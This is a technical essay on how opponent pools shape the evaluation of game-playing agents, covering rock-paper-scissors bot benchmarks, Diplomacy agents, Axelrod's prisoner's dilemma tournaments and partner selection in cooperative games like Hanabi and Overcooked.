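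The 2023 paper lists the Q-learning agent's combined score as 8.10, which doesn't follow from the other two columns. Subtracting 8.62 from −0.52 gives −9.14, while adding them gives 8.10, so the researchers probably made a sign error. The paper reports 8.1 as the best result among its basic learning agents, but with the right sign, the Q-learning agent is about level with random play.

Random play itself has a true largest loss of zero, and the reported 9.31 comes from picking the largest of 43 noisy averages.

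### How close the pool comes to the true worst case

An agent's largest loss is a useful measure only if some program in the pool can exploit its weaknesses. To check this, Lanctot and colleagues trained eight exploiters for each of the 43 programs. Four used Q-learning and four used IMPALA, a reinforcement-learning system with a neural network. Within each group, the exploiters differed in how many past rounds they received as input. For each program, the researchers took the best result of the eight.

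On average, the trained exploiters won by 420.3 points, and the strongest opponent in the pool won by 316.1, or 75.2% as much. For most programs, this percentage was between 50% and 100%. The researchers considered this consistent enough to use the pool in place of trained exploiters, which take far more computing power.

The 75.2% is probably too high for the programs people care about. Five of the weakest programs already lose by 997 points or more to an opponent in the pool, so a trained exploiter could hardly beat them by more. Leaving those five out lowers the overall share to at most 66%.

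Trained exploiters can miss weaknesses too. The program that plays the digits of pi would lose all 1,000 rounds to an opponent that knew the sequence, yet nothing in the pool beats it by more than 81 points. The 70-billion-parameter language model always makes the same move after the same history, so an opponent running a copy of it could predict every move and win the match by 1,000 points, but the model's largest reported loss is 45.8.

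Adding such an opponent to the pool would lower the language model's pool score from 201 to about 174, raise its largest loss to 1,000, and lower its combined score from 155 to about −826. A low largest loss is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe, but a high one is much stronger evidence of a problem, because a particular program has already beaten the agent by that much.

### Training on the pool and testing on held-out programs

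PopRL has the second-highest pool score in the two tables, after Greenberg, but it trained against the same 43 programs that the test uses. It extends IMPALA by playing some training matches against another learning copy of itself, which should discourage exploitable habits. It also trains to identify which program it is facing.

Lanctot and colleagues used a simpler IMPALA agent to measure the effect of familiarity with opponents. The agent reached a pool score of about 220 when trained against all 43 programs. They then trained it on 33 programs and tested it on the other ten, and repeated this with 50 different splits. Its average score against the held-out programs was 120 to 130, more than 40% lower. Training the agent to identify opponents raised the held-out score by roughly 11 to 16 points.

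Since the 50 splits sample the whole pool fairly evenly, the held-out average is roughly comparable with a pool score. On that basis, the large language model's 201 is more impressive than the IMPALA agent's 220, because the language model never practised against any of these programs. The paper reports no held-out score for PopRL to compare with its 258. Greenberg may also have benefited, to a lesser degree, from practice against programs in the pool, since Bédard-Couture and Kharma mention that entrants in the second competition could test their programs against the winners of the first.

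The held-out score is still far above zero, so some of what was learned carries over to unseen opponents. A separate experiment suggests that this may be because the programs share some patterns, even though their programmers worked independently. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the moves of 30 programs, and it was right 69.1% of the time in games between them. In games between the 13 programs it had never seen, it was right 55.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

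### Should the two measures count equally?

Lanctot and colleagues describe the combined score as one simple choice and say that other weights may suit other purposes. Subtracting one measure from the other is meaningful because both are in points per match. But weighting them equally requires a stronger assumption about future opponents than it seems.

Half of the combined score is

½ · s(i) + ½ · minⱼ u(i,j)

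This is the agent's expected score if half of its opponents are drawn at random from the pool and the other half are the program that beats it most heavily. More generally, ranking agents by s(i) − λ · e(i) is equivalent to assuming that the worst opponent plays in an extra λ/(1 + λ) of matches.

Greenberg stays first under any sensible weight, but some lower places depend on this choice. PhasenBott ranks above Biopic until the extra share exceeds 32%. PopRL ranks above Iocaine Powder until that share exceeds one third, although only three points separate their pool scores.

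In a tournament with a fixed field, RussRocker4 meets its worst opponent once in 43 matches, and it is clearly a better entry than random play. If opponents can study an agent and choose how to play against it, the worst case deserves much more weight, but the largest loss within the pool then probably understates it. It is hard to think of a situation in which the worst case should get exactly half the weight. The assumed opponents also differ between agents, because each agent gets its own worst opponent, whereas Nash averaging scores every agent against the same team.

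Adding a copy of a program already in the pool doesn't change the largest loss, an advantage it shares with Nash averaging. Reporting it separately from the average keeps this advantage and lets readers choose their own weights. The combined score is best treated as a convenient way to sort a table.

### Results from 2026

In the main follow-up, *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same 43 programs and the same measures. They repeated the language-model test with Google's Gemma 3 models and also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to write complete rock-paper-scissors programs.

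In each of 20 rounds, the researchers compute an equilibrium mixture of the programs written so far and ask the model for a new program that beats it. Depending on the version, they give the model the opponents' code, a description of how the opponents play, or no information about them. Some versions also let the model revise a program using its score. AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary system, searches through many variations. The researchers use the tournament programs only in the final test.

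| Method | Pool score | Largest loss | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) choosing each move | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |
| Programs revised after feedback, five opponents' code shown | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
| Programs written in one attempt, opponents described | 130.2 | 66.7 | 63.5 |
| Programs written in one attempt, nothing about opponents | 135.3 | 614.2 | −478.9 |
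| Programs evolved with AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 | 25.4 |

The two versions written in one attempt have nearly the same pool score, but the version with no information about its opponents has a serious weakness that is visible only in its largest loss.

AlphaEvolve's pool score may be low because the equilibrium mixture gives weak programs less and less weight as the programs improve. Exploiting weak opponents then adds little to a program's score during the search, so the search produces programs that are harder to beat but score lower in a pool with many weak opponents.

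The best single run had a pool score of 238.3, which would rank third among the tournament programs. The published figures imply that its largest loss was at least 90, so it would rank fourth at best by combined score. In the table of averages above, none of these agents matched Iocaine Powder or Greenberg on either measure. However, Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025, and newer models might do much better.

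*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) uses rock-paper-scissors to compare newer language models with people. Its 15 opponents are different programs, its matches last 300 rounds, and a win adds 3 points while a loss subtracts 1, so its scores can't be compared directly with these.

### Other games

Lanctot and colleagues' benchmark needs a collection of programs that can exploit one another's mistakes, and somebody would have to write such programs for another game. The researchers also say that other games may need different measures, and that they aren't proposing a general method for comparing learning algorithms.

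Hennes and colleagues tried the measures on Leduc hold'em, a small version of poker with a six-card deck, in matches of 100 hands. Their pool had only three programs: a near-equilibrium player, one that always calls and one that always folds. Equilibrium play can profit from mistakes in poker, unlike in rock-paper-scissors, and the near-equilibrium player had a pool score of 39.8 and a largest loss of zero. The AlphaEvolve programs scored 49.3 with a largest loss of 4.4, so they rank higher unless the largest loss is given more than about twice the weight of the pool score.

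However, this pool is a poor test of the worst case. None of its three programs adapts to its opponent, so an agent with an obvious habit could play all three without being exploited.

Lanctot and colleagues suggest that testing against a pool may be the only satisfactory way to evaluate agents in games like Diplomacy, where no strategy is clearly optimal. The average is easy to use in Diplomacy, as the Diplodocus test showed. The largest loss is harder to measure, because an agent faces six other players at once and its worst result may come from a particular combination of them. There are thousands of possible lineups, so an evaluator would have to search for that combination instead of looking it up in a table.

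## How much the ranking depends on who is in the pool

Nobody disputes that an agent's score depends on its opponents. The dispute is about how often a different pool would change the order of the agents. Two kinds of opponent are enough to do it. Suppose agents X and Y have these average scores:

| Agent | against weak opponents | against strong opponents | pool half weak | pool one quarter weak |
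|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.600 | 0.450 |
| Y | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.575 | 0.5125 |

X scores higher than Y against weak opponents but lower against strong ones. X leads in the half-and-half pool but falls behind Y when three quarters of the opponents are strong. If a share q of the pool is weak, X scores 0.30 + 0.60q and Y scores 0.45 + 0.25q. They tie when q = 0.15/0.35, or about 43%.

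X and Y both do well against weak opponents and badly against strong ones. The example contains no cycle, and the two agents never have to play each other.

### When a ranking can flip

For each opponent j, let d(j) be X's average score minus Y's:

d(j) = u(X,j) − u(Y,j)

X's lead in the pool is then

Σⱼ w(j) · d(j)

If X scores higher than Y against every opponent, X ranks above Y however the opponents are weighted. If X scores higher against some opponents and Y scores higher against others, some pools will put X ahead and others will put Y ahead. The same is true of a seven-player game, with lineups in place of single opponents.

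How easily the order flips depends on the size of the lead compared with the spread of d. Moving a share m of the weight between opponents changes the lead by at most m · (max d − min d). A lead of L therefore survives any change that moves less than

L / (max d − min d)

of the weight. In the half-and-half pool, X's lead is 0.025 and d ranges from −0.15 to +0.20, so moving about 7% of the weight is enough to erase it.

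Under the Bradley-Terry model, the order of two agents can't flip between pools, because the stronger agent has the higher expected score against every opponent. Anyone who expects a fitted rating to stay accurate in a new pool is therefore assuming that few pairs of agents resemble X and Y.

Rankings in games scored in points depend especially heavily on the pool, since a few opponents can produce enormous values of d. Samothrakis, Perez and colleagues describe this problem in *Predicting Dominance Rankings for Score-based Games*, using the Ms Pac-Man vs Ghosts Competition. Entrants wrote programs to control either Ms Pac-Man, who collects points, or the ghosts, who try to keep her score down. The organisers ranked entries by average score and found that a program could place high by doing extremely well against a few opponents, even if its results against the rest were only average.

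Suppose one Ms Pac-Man program averages 60,000 points against one weak ghost team and 10,000 against each of nine others, while a second program averages 14,000 against each of the ten. The first program ranks higher, with an average of 15,000 across the pool. If the weak team withdraws, the first program's average falls to 10,000 and it ranks below the second.

Samothrakis and colleagues propose comparing two programs against the same ghost team and counting only which one scores higher. Under this method, the specialist wins one comparison in ten. A single opponent can no longer decide the ranking, but the result still depends on which ghost teams are in the pool.

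### SearchBot in two Diplomacy pools

Jacob and colleagues (2021) and Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) each tested the Diplomacy agent SearchBot in a different pool, using the released version and settings. SearchBot scored 13.4% ± 0.5% in the 2021 pool and 7% ± 1% in the 2022 pool. Sampling error is very unlikely to explain a drop of that size.

RMBot scored 31.3% in 2021, and HedgeBot scored 14% in 2022. Both search for an equilibrium with networks trained on human games, but they are different programs, so their scores don't make a sound second comparison. RMBot finds the equilibrium with an algorithm called regret matching, while HedgeBot uses one called hedge, and the 2022 team had retrained HedgeBot's networks with a newer design.

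The choice of algorithm seems to matter little. Jacob and colleagues also ran a version of their pool in which HedgeBot took the place of piKL-HedgeBot. HedgeBot scored 31.7% ± 0.7% there and RMBot 32.2% ± 0.7%. The fairer comparison is therefore between HedgeBot's own two scores:

| Agent | 2021 pool | 2022 pool | What changed in the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | 13.4% | 7% | nothing |
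| HedgeBot | 31.7% | 14% | retrained networks |

Newer networks would hardly make HedgeBot 17 points worse, so the pool probably accounts for most of its drop as well.

The rules of the games could also have differed. Both teams used sum-of-squares scoring for draws. The 2022 team trained its agents and ran its tournament against people under a rule that ended games at random from 1909 onwards. Its description of the pool test doesn't give an ending rule, and the 2021 paper mentions no random ending. If the 2022 pool games were shorter, players would have had less time to build leads, and scores should have moved closer to the par score of 14.3%. That could explain part of HedgeBot's drop but not SearchBot's, because SearchBot's score moved away from par.

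The makeup of the pools is a better explanation. Imitators, counting DipNet RL, filled half the seats in the 2021 pool but took about 18% of the points, which left the four planning agents with an average of 23.4%. If those four had played only one another, their average would have been 14.3%. About nine percentage points of their average score therefore came from having imitators on the board.

The 2022 pool had no pure imitators. All eight baselines planned at least one turn ahead, and two were closely related to HedgeBot. However strong an agent is, it scores about average against equally strong opponents, so HedgeBot's 14% is not surprising.

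HedgeBot finished well ahead of SearchBot both times, so their order did not flip. The results do show that scores from different pools can't be compared directly. In the 2022 pool, Diplodocus-Low scored 29% and HedgeBot scored less than half as much. A reader who saw only that 29% and HedgeBot's 31.7% from the other pool might conclude that HedgeBot was the better agent.

### Replacing one agent in eight

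Jacob and colleagues also ran a more controlled test, in which their pool played six times with the same seven agents and a different eighth. The eighth was each of five versions of piKL-HedgeBot in turn, and then HedgeBot. The versions differ in λ, the penalty for straying from human play, so the one with λ = 0.1 plays most like a human.

| Eighth agent | Its own score | RMBot | BRBot | SearchBot |
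|---|---|---|---|---|
| piKL-HedgeBot, λ = 0.1 | 15.6% | 36.8% | 18.2% | 16.1% (printed as 36.1%) |
| piKL-HedgeBot, λ = 0.01 | 29.9% | 31.7% | 16.3% | 14.1% |
| piKL-HedgeBot, λ = 0.001 | 32.9% | 31.3% | 16.1% | 13.4% |
| piKL-HedgeBot, λ = 0.0001 | 31.8% | 31.8% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| piKL-HedgeBot, λ = 0.00001 | 31.9% | 32.2% | 15.0% | 13.0% |
| HedgeBot | 31.7% | 32.2% | 14.7% | 14.1% |

The paper gives SearchBot 36.1% in the first row, but this must be a misprint. The pool's eight scores should add up to 114.3%. They add up to 134.5% with SearchBot at 36.1%, and to 114.5% with SearchBot at 16.1%.

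RMBot lost 5.5 points when the strongest version of piKL-HedgeBot replaced the weakest. That is a large effect for changing one of the pool's eight agents, and much larger than the standard errors of about one point. Yet with the misprint corrected, the seven permanent agents finished in the same order all six times.

This is good evidence that small changes in membership don't reorder a ranking with wide gaps, but weaker evidence for rankings with narrow gaps. BRBot's lead over SearchBot varied between 0.6 and 2.7 points, with a standard error of about 0.8, so those two could easily have swapped places. The change was also mild, because all six candidates for the eighth place in the pool search for an equilibrium around human-like moves. Giving a quarter of the pool's seats to a new kind of player would be a harder test.

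### Agents that depend on their partners

Diplomacy players need one another's support, so changing the pool changes whom an agent can work with as well as how strong its opponents are. DipNet RL, the version of DipNet trained further by self-play, is an early example. According to Bakhtin and colleagues' summary of the 2019 result, it played better in populations of self-play agents and worse against a population of imitation agents.

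Jacob and colleagues later published scores for the same two programs, and these scores allow a partial check. Where the lone player is the same program as the other six, the table uses the par score.

| One copy of | among six DipNet RLs | among six DipNets | among six Blueprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet RL | 14.3% (par) | 18.9% | 10.5% |
| DipNet | 6.7% | 14.3% (par) | 11.6% |
| Gain from self-play training | +7.6 | +4.6 | −1.1 |

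DipNet RL clearly scored above par among six DipNets, where its training was worth nearly eight points. Among six Blueprints, which are imitation agents, the same training had no measurable effect, since the deficit of 1.1 points is within sampling error.

Replacing DipNet with DipNet RL in a pool would also affect the stronger agents unequally. BRBot scored 16.2 points more than SearchBot among six DipNets, but only 8.5 more among six DipNet RLs.

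DORA is a much more extreme case. Two DORAs from separate runs of the same training procedure scored only 7.5% and 3.2% when each played alone against six copies of the other. In a pool made up of copies of one DORA, that DORA would score 14.3% and the other would score about half that or less. Filling the pool with copies of the other DORA instead would reverse the ranking, though neither is better in any general sense.

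A single number can't describe how strong each DORA agent is, because each looks clearly stronger among copies of itself. Bakhtin and colleagues call this result the first strong evidence that Diplomacy has multiple equilibria. They note that earlier self-play work in multiplayer poker had not run into this incompatibility. Poker players have far less reason to help one another, but there are also more than two of them, so the number of players alone is probably not the cause.

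### Axelrod's tournaments

The best-known ranking from a mixed pool dates from around 1980, when the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other gets none.

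Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. It had the highest average score in a field of 14 entries plus a random player, and it won again against more than 60 entries from people who knew the earlier result. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Axelrod describes recalculating the later tournament with six heavily altered mixtures of entrants. Tit for tat won five of them and came second in the sixth.

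That is an impressive degree of stability, but the game shows what it rests on. Tit for tat can never score more than its opponent in a match, so it can only win a tournament by collecting good results from many partners. Suppose a field contains a share c of players that always cooperate, a share t of tit-for-tat players and a share a of players that always defect. Over 200 rounds, the averages are

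tit for tat: 600c + 600t + 199a

always defect: 1,000c + 204t + 200a

Tit for tat leads when 396t is greater than 400c + a, so it needs slightly more players that retaliate than players that cooperate no matter what. Many of the programs entered in Axelrod's tournament retaliated, and all six altered mixtures drew on those same programs.

Axelrod calculated that tit for two tats, a program that retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the earlier tournament if anyone had entered it. When someone entered it in the later tournament, it finished 24th.

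Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) later changed the pool more drastically. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, they trained strategies against more than 170 opponents, including many of the classic ones. The trained strategies won standard tournaments against those opponents, finishing ahead of tit for tat, but they won partly because they had trained against the same pool.

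### SocialGym's evidence for stable ratings

In *SOCIALGYM*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) provide the strongest recent evidence that opponents may not matter much. They tested ten language models, from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 to GPT-5-mini, on 22 games, including the prisoner's dilemma, bargaining, bluffing games and hidden-role games like Werewolf. They used 18 of the games to fit one Bradley-Terry rating per model, with about 3,700 comparisons for each model.

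In the first of two checks, they refitted each model's rating using only its results against the top three models, then the middle four, then the bottom three, while holding the opponents' ratings fixed. This moved a rating by 8 Elo points on average, or about one percentage point of expected score between evenly matched players.

They also sorted each model's opponents into stronger, similar and weaker groups and compared the observed win rates with the predicted ones. The two rates were within two percentage points in 21 of 25 cases. The largest differences were about four points. For example, GPT-4o had a 38% win rate against its one stronger opponent, compared with the 42% predicted from its rating.

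This check would have revealed a pair like X and Y. If their scores are read as win rates, X rates 235 Elo points above Y against weak opponents and 112 points below Y against strong ones. Among these models and games, then, performance against strong opponents is closely correlated with performance against weak ones.

There are several reasons not to carry this result over to Diplomacy:

- The win-rate check is easier to pass than it looks. A Bradley-Terry fit makes each model's total of predicted wins match its actual total almost exactly. All of GPT-5-mini's opponents fall in the weaker group, so its 68% was bound to agree with the predicted 68%.
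- Averages over groups can hide individual pairings. A model that does unexpectedly well against one strong rival and badly against another shows no discrepancy.
- Some models are very close together. Five of the nine gaps between neighbours in the ranking are 12 points or less, so shifts of about 8 points could reorder them.
- The scoring removes most of the reason to cooperate. A model wins a match by finishing with more points than its opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player that always defects then can't lose to anyone, and tit for tat can't win. He and colleagues left four cooperation and coordination games out of the ratings altogether.
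- In the hidden-role games, one model fills every seat on a team. It never has to work with an unfamiliar teammate, which is exactly where DORA fails.

The choice of games affected the ranking far more than the choice of opponents did. The correlation with the overall ranking was 0.04 for rankings from the two rated economic games and 0.47 for those from the bluffing games. The small Qwen3 model came last overall but first in Sheriff of Nottingham, a game about smuggling and bribes. The opponent check combines all 18 games, so opposite opponent effects in different games could cancel out.

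### When to expect each result

These findings are compatible. Rankings should hold up when the pool changes if the agents learned in similar ways, the game rewards only beating the other side, and the gaps between agents are wide. The SocialGym models fit the first two conditions fairly well because all are language models trained largely on human text, and nobody had tuned one to beat another. Most of the gaps in the 2021 Diplomacy pool were wide, so they fit the third.

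The ranking is more likely to flip when an agent was built to exploit a particular kind of player, as with BRBot, when agents need partners who share their habits, as with DORA, or when a few opponents give away very large scores. The concern is greatest when researchers compare agents from different training methods, which is also when they most want a comparison.

Some of this can be checked without playing any new games. In the 2021 pool, every seat had the same chance w(j) of going to each agent j. To estimate an agent's score under different chances v(j), a researcher can reweight each recorded game by

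Π v(j) / w(j)

where the product runs over the other six seats. Suppose the researcher wants to know what happens if imitators fill three quarters of the seats instead of half. Each imitator on the board multiplies a game's weight by 1.5, and each other opponent multiplies it by 0.5. The uneven weights cut the effective number of games by a factor of 1.25⁶, or about 3.8, so the standard error roughly doubles. That is good enough to test any lead of more than a few points. It can't show what would happen with a type of agent that never played.

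Settling the wider question would require testing the same agents against more than one pool. A team could play each of the ten agents from the Diplodocus test against both the 2021 and 2022 pools, with the same ending rule and search settings throughout. At 1,000 games per agent in each pool, the test would take 20,000 games. The standard error would be about one point for each score and about two points for a change in the gap between two agents. The team could then count how many of the 45 pairs of agents changed order by more than chance would explain. It could also apply SocialGym's check to the same games, by rating each agent separately against imitators, searchers and self-play agents instead of against strong, middling and weak opponents.

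Every agent in the two existing pools learned directly or indirectly from human games, so a third pool should include DORAs from several training runs. The published results suggest that most pairs of agents would probably keep their order across the two human-derived pools and that most reversals would come from the third, but the games would have to be played to confirm this.

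## Which baselines to include

The baselines in a pool determine what an agent's average score against that pool estimates. Three aims are common, and each calls for a different pool.

If a team wants to predict how its agent will score against the opponents it is likely to meet, the pool should contain the same kinds of opponents in similar proportions. For example, if most players on a Diplomacy website play in much the same way, most of the pool should play that way too.

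A pool for measuring breadth of competence should include every style of play the team can find, in roughly equal shares, regardless of how common each style is. Ten programs that play alike add little more than one would.

Measuring progress over time requires a fixed set of opponents. If this year's agent scores 20% and next year's scores 25%, the gain is hard to interpret unless both played the same programs. Updating the pool every year to keep it realistic therefore makes it unsuitable for tracking progress. An old program still works as a baseline, even if it doesn't resemble any opponent that agents will face in the future.

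### Human-like agents or equilibrium seekers

Jacob and colleagues included both imitation agents and equilibrium-seeking agents in their Diplomacy pool. Bakhtin and colleagues left out pure imitation agents but still called their pool human-like. This makes some sense, because an agent that copies human moves doesn't necessarily play like a person. It has few examples to copy in unusual positions, and one bad move there leads to even more unusual positions.

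*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on one another's hints. A team can score up to 25 points, but three mistakes reduce its score to zero. The researchers trained imitation agents on 46,525 three-player games from a Hanabi website, and teams of these agents scored zero in 71% of games. No human team scored below 14 in the 1,221 three-player games the researchers released.

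They then trained the agents further by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the imitation agent's choices. The share of three-player games that scored zero fell to 0.3%, while accuracy in predicting human moves dropped by a few percentage points. Agents like these are probably better stand-ins for people than pure imitators are, which is also the best argument for the pool that Bakhtin and colleagues chose.

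Any pool that tests breadth should include agents that seek an equilibrium. In games that require cooperation, these agents should come from several training runs. Two DORA agents were trained with the same procedure, yet each scored far below an equal share when it played among copies of the other.

### How strong the opponents should be

Drawing opponents at random produces a very uneven spread of strength. Jaśkowski, Liskowski and colleagues (2013) showed this in *Improving Coevolution by Random Sampling*, using simple programs for the board game Othello. Each program gives a weight to each of the 64 squares and picks the move that leads to the best weighted count of pieces. The researchers created 500,000 programs with random weights and measured each one's average score over 1,000 pairs of games against other random programs. All scored below 80%, and most were mediocre.

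An average over such opponents therefore hardly reflects how well an agent plays against strong ones. The researchers compared five training methods by testing 120 trained players from each, first against random programs and then against one another. Some methods use coevolution, in which players improve by competing with other evolving players.

| Training method | Score against random programs | Score against the other methods' players |
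|---|---|---|
| Evolution against random programs | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| Two-population coevolution plus random programs | 86.4% | 51.3% |
| One-population coevolution plus random programs | 83.6% | 54.9% |
| One-population coevolution | 80.3% | 50.0% |
| Two-population coevolution | 80.0% | 46.2% |

Evolution against random programs came first in one test and second to last in the other. It had an advantage in the test it won, because its players had trained against the same kind of program they faced there.

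Jaśkowski and colleagues suggest a performance profile, which sorts opponents by strength and shows the average score at each level. Evolution against random programs scores higher than one-population coevolution plus random programs against weaker opponents, but the two profiles cross at opponents who themselves score about 68%. The overall average doesn't show this crossover because few random programs are that strong.

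Opponents far below the tested agents' level also waste games. The last column shows how many games each of two agents 50 Elo points apart must play before the difference in their scores is twice its standard error, assuming the Bradley-Terry model holds.

| Opponent's rating | Weaker agent's score | Stronger agent's score | Games per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal to the weaker agent's | 50.0% | 57.1% | about 390 |
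| 400 points lower | 90.9% | 93.0% | about 1,300 |
| 800 points lower | 99.0% | 99.3% | about 11,400 |

A pool of opponents can fail to separate models if each opponent is either too weak or too strong. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 play Connect Four against two opponents. One moved at random, and the other used Monte Carlo tree search, which judges moves by playing out many simulated games. Each model won all ten games against the random player and none of ten against the search program, so the win rates can't be used to rank the models. Versions of the search program with fewer simulations per move would have provided opponents of intermediate strength.

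#### What weak agents are good for

Deliberately weak opponents, like the seed programs in the rock-paper-scissors tournaments, test whether an agent can profit from mistakes. They can also expose weaknesses that stronger ones don't. *ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) tested language models and trained agents at Exploding Kittens, a card game with a lot of luck. The language model Qwen3-30B won 74% of its games against a bot with hand-written rules but only 50% against a player that moved at random.

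Random play was harder to beat than the hand-written rules for both language models in the study and for all 20 leading trained agents. Evaluators should therefore measure a baseline's strength instead of guessing it from the design.

The argument against including weak agents is that they can dominate an average. In the 2021 Diplomacy pool, imitators raised the planning agents' average score by about nine percentage points. A pool meant to predict results should contain the same share of weak players as the agent will meet in practice. For other aims, it is usually better to report scores against weak players separately.

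### Several versions of one agent

Ananda Kumar's tournaments show how a ranking can change when one family of agents makes up a larger share of the pool. Kumar compared five training recipes by entering ten saved agents from each in a 50-agent round robin. The 20 with the highest ratings went on to a playoff. Nine of those 20 came from one recipe, B-grpo, whose share of the pool rose from 20% to 45%.

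| Agent | Games won, 50-agent round robin | Games won, 20-agent playoff |
|---|---|---|
| Final agent of recipe A | 58.5% | 53.9% |
| Leading agent of recipe B-grpo | 57.0% | 54.5% |

Neither agent had changed, and a swing of about two points is too large to be chance with this many games. But the weaker agents had also left, which may explain most of the swing. The recipe A agent won 76% of its games against its easiest opponent in the round robin and only 37% against its hardest, a much wider range than the B-grpo agent's.

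Two entries that use the same model don't necessarily play alike. In *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models at ten strategy board games such as Splendor and Carcassonne, with three players per match. They entered three of the models twice, each time with a different harness, the software that manages a model's tools and memory. GPT-5.6-Sol outranked 75.4% of its opponents with one harness and 75.6% with the other. In individual games, however, the difference ranged from 21 points in favor of one harness to 29 points in favor of the other. Each of those results comes from only 12 appearances, so some of the variation is luck, but the two entries clearly don't play identically. Comparing their moves in the same positions would be a more direct check.

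#### Copies of the tested agent

In the Diplodocus test, about 32% of the games that counted had more than one copy of the tested agent. Including these games makes sense if the agent will often meet itself, as a popular program on a public website might. Otherwise, they mainly measure how well the agent coordinates with itself, and evaluators should report them separately.

A more informative test uses agents from other runs of the same training method. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) includes such a test for Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup in a shared kitchen. This kind of test would reveal the problem with DORA, which would not show up in games between copies from a single run.

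### Published programs or retrained ones

An evaluator can run an older agent exactly as released or retrain it with current networks. The choice matters little if the agent is only an opponent and every tested agent faces the same version, but it matters much more if the agent is listed in the results table for comparison, as SearchBot was, with its older networks, in the Diplodocus test.

Released programs are the right choice for comparing what people can use. To compare training methods, researchers need to retrain the older agents with the same network design and computing budget. The risk of retraining is that a team may tune a rival method less carefully than its own.

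In their Hanabi comparison, Dizdarević and colleagues left the best two-player method, off-belief learning, out of the three-player table because the released program had no three-player version. They trained the other methods themselves, but used networks with memory for some and without memory for others. Differences between the scores therefore reflect the networks as well as the methods.

The harness, which is the software around a model, can also affect its results. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed only the harness and kept the opponents, seats and starting conditions the same. Qwen3.8-Max outranked 33% of its opponents at Splendor with one harness and 92% with the other. There were only six matched scenarios, and the result is not statistically significant after correction for the four comparisons (p = 0.125), but it is still a good reason to record the harness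 as part of the baseline.

### Choosing partners in cooperative games

Researchers who study cooperation with unfamiliar partners have examined the choice of a pool of test partners more closely than most other researchers.

Melting Pot, Google DeepMind's collection of multiplayer test games, includes ready-made bots called background populations. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) uses the three official bots for a Melting Pot game about mining: a cooperator, a defector and a mixture of the two. Each bot plays 100 episodes with the tested agent. Other teams can repeat the test exactly, but three bots cover only a few ways to play.

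*PopGen* (2026) instead uses four hand-written partners for each game. One of its Overcooked partners only fetches onions and fills the pot, while another waits for the soup to cook and then serves it. In a hunting game, one partner chases only stags, which it can't catch alone. When an agent does badly with such a partner, it is easy to see what went wrong.

#### Selecting partners by the response they require

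Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, generate a large number of candidates and then select a varied set. To create a candidate, they add bonuses for particular events, such as picking up an onion, to the ordinary game reward r:

r + Σₖ w(k) · φ(k)

φ(k) indicates whether event k happened, and w(k) is the size of the bonus or penalty. Each candidate also has a partner trained to get the best result with it, and this partner approximates a best response.

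Their main idea is to select for variety in these best responses. Two candidates may look different but require the same behaviour from a teammate, in which case the second one tests little that is new. The researchers count the events in each best response's play to get a list of numbers θ(i), and put the products θ(i) · θ(j) in a table. They then look for the set of candidates whose table has the largest determinant. For two candidates, this is

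|θ(1)|² · |θ(2)|² − (θ(1) · θ(2))²

which is zero if their best responses behave identically. Adding a clone to any set also makes the determinant zero, so the method excludes clones before the test begins. Nash averaging deals with clones only afterwards, through the weights.

Wang and colleagues also add earlier, weaker versions of the selected partners. They divide the tested agent's score with each partner by the best response's score with that partner, so that partners with whom no agent can score highly don't lower the average. They then average only the middle half of these ratios, which makes the result more stable but discards the worst quarter, the part needed to judge worst-case performance.

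To check the selection, they ranked five training methods by their results with people in two Overcooked kitchens and compared that ranking with the rankings from three kinds of artificial partner. The correlations below are 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Plain self-play came last in every ranking, which inflates all the correlations, so the table also gives them without it.

| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring, without self-play | Counter Circuit, without self-play |
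|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval selection | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Imitation agent | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.80 |

Five methods and two kitchens are too few for firm conclusions, but the poor result for self-play agents fits a warning from Wang and colleagues. They say that if researchers generate training and test partners in the same way, the test will be unreliable because the two groups will be alike. The remaining weakness of their own method is that somebody has to choose which events to reward.

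Later work has kept parts of this approach. *CooT* (2025) reuses the selection method, with ten partners in most kitchens, plus their earlier versions. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* selects 12 of 60 candidates per kitchen and has the tested agent play both roles with each partner. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports results with AI partners, an imitation agent and real people separately.

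### Does the Diplodocus pool favour Diplodocus?

The warning about similar training and test partners also applies to Bakhtin and colleagues' pool. Five of its eight baselines plan with the same search algorithm as Diplodocus, and seven of the eight rely directly on networks that imitate people. When Diplodocus holds one seat, agents using that algorithm fill an average of 3.75 of the other six. Bakhtin and colleagues did not set out to test whether this helps their agent, so what follows is an inference from how they built the pool.

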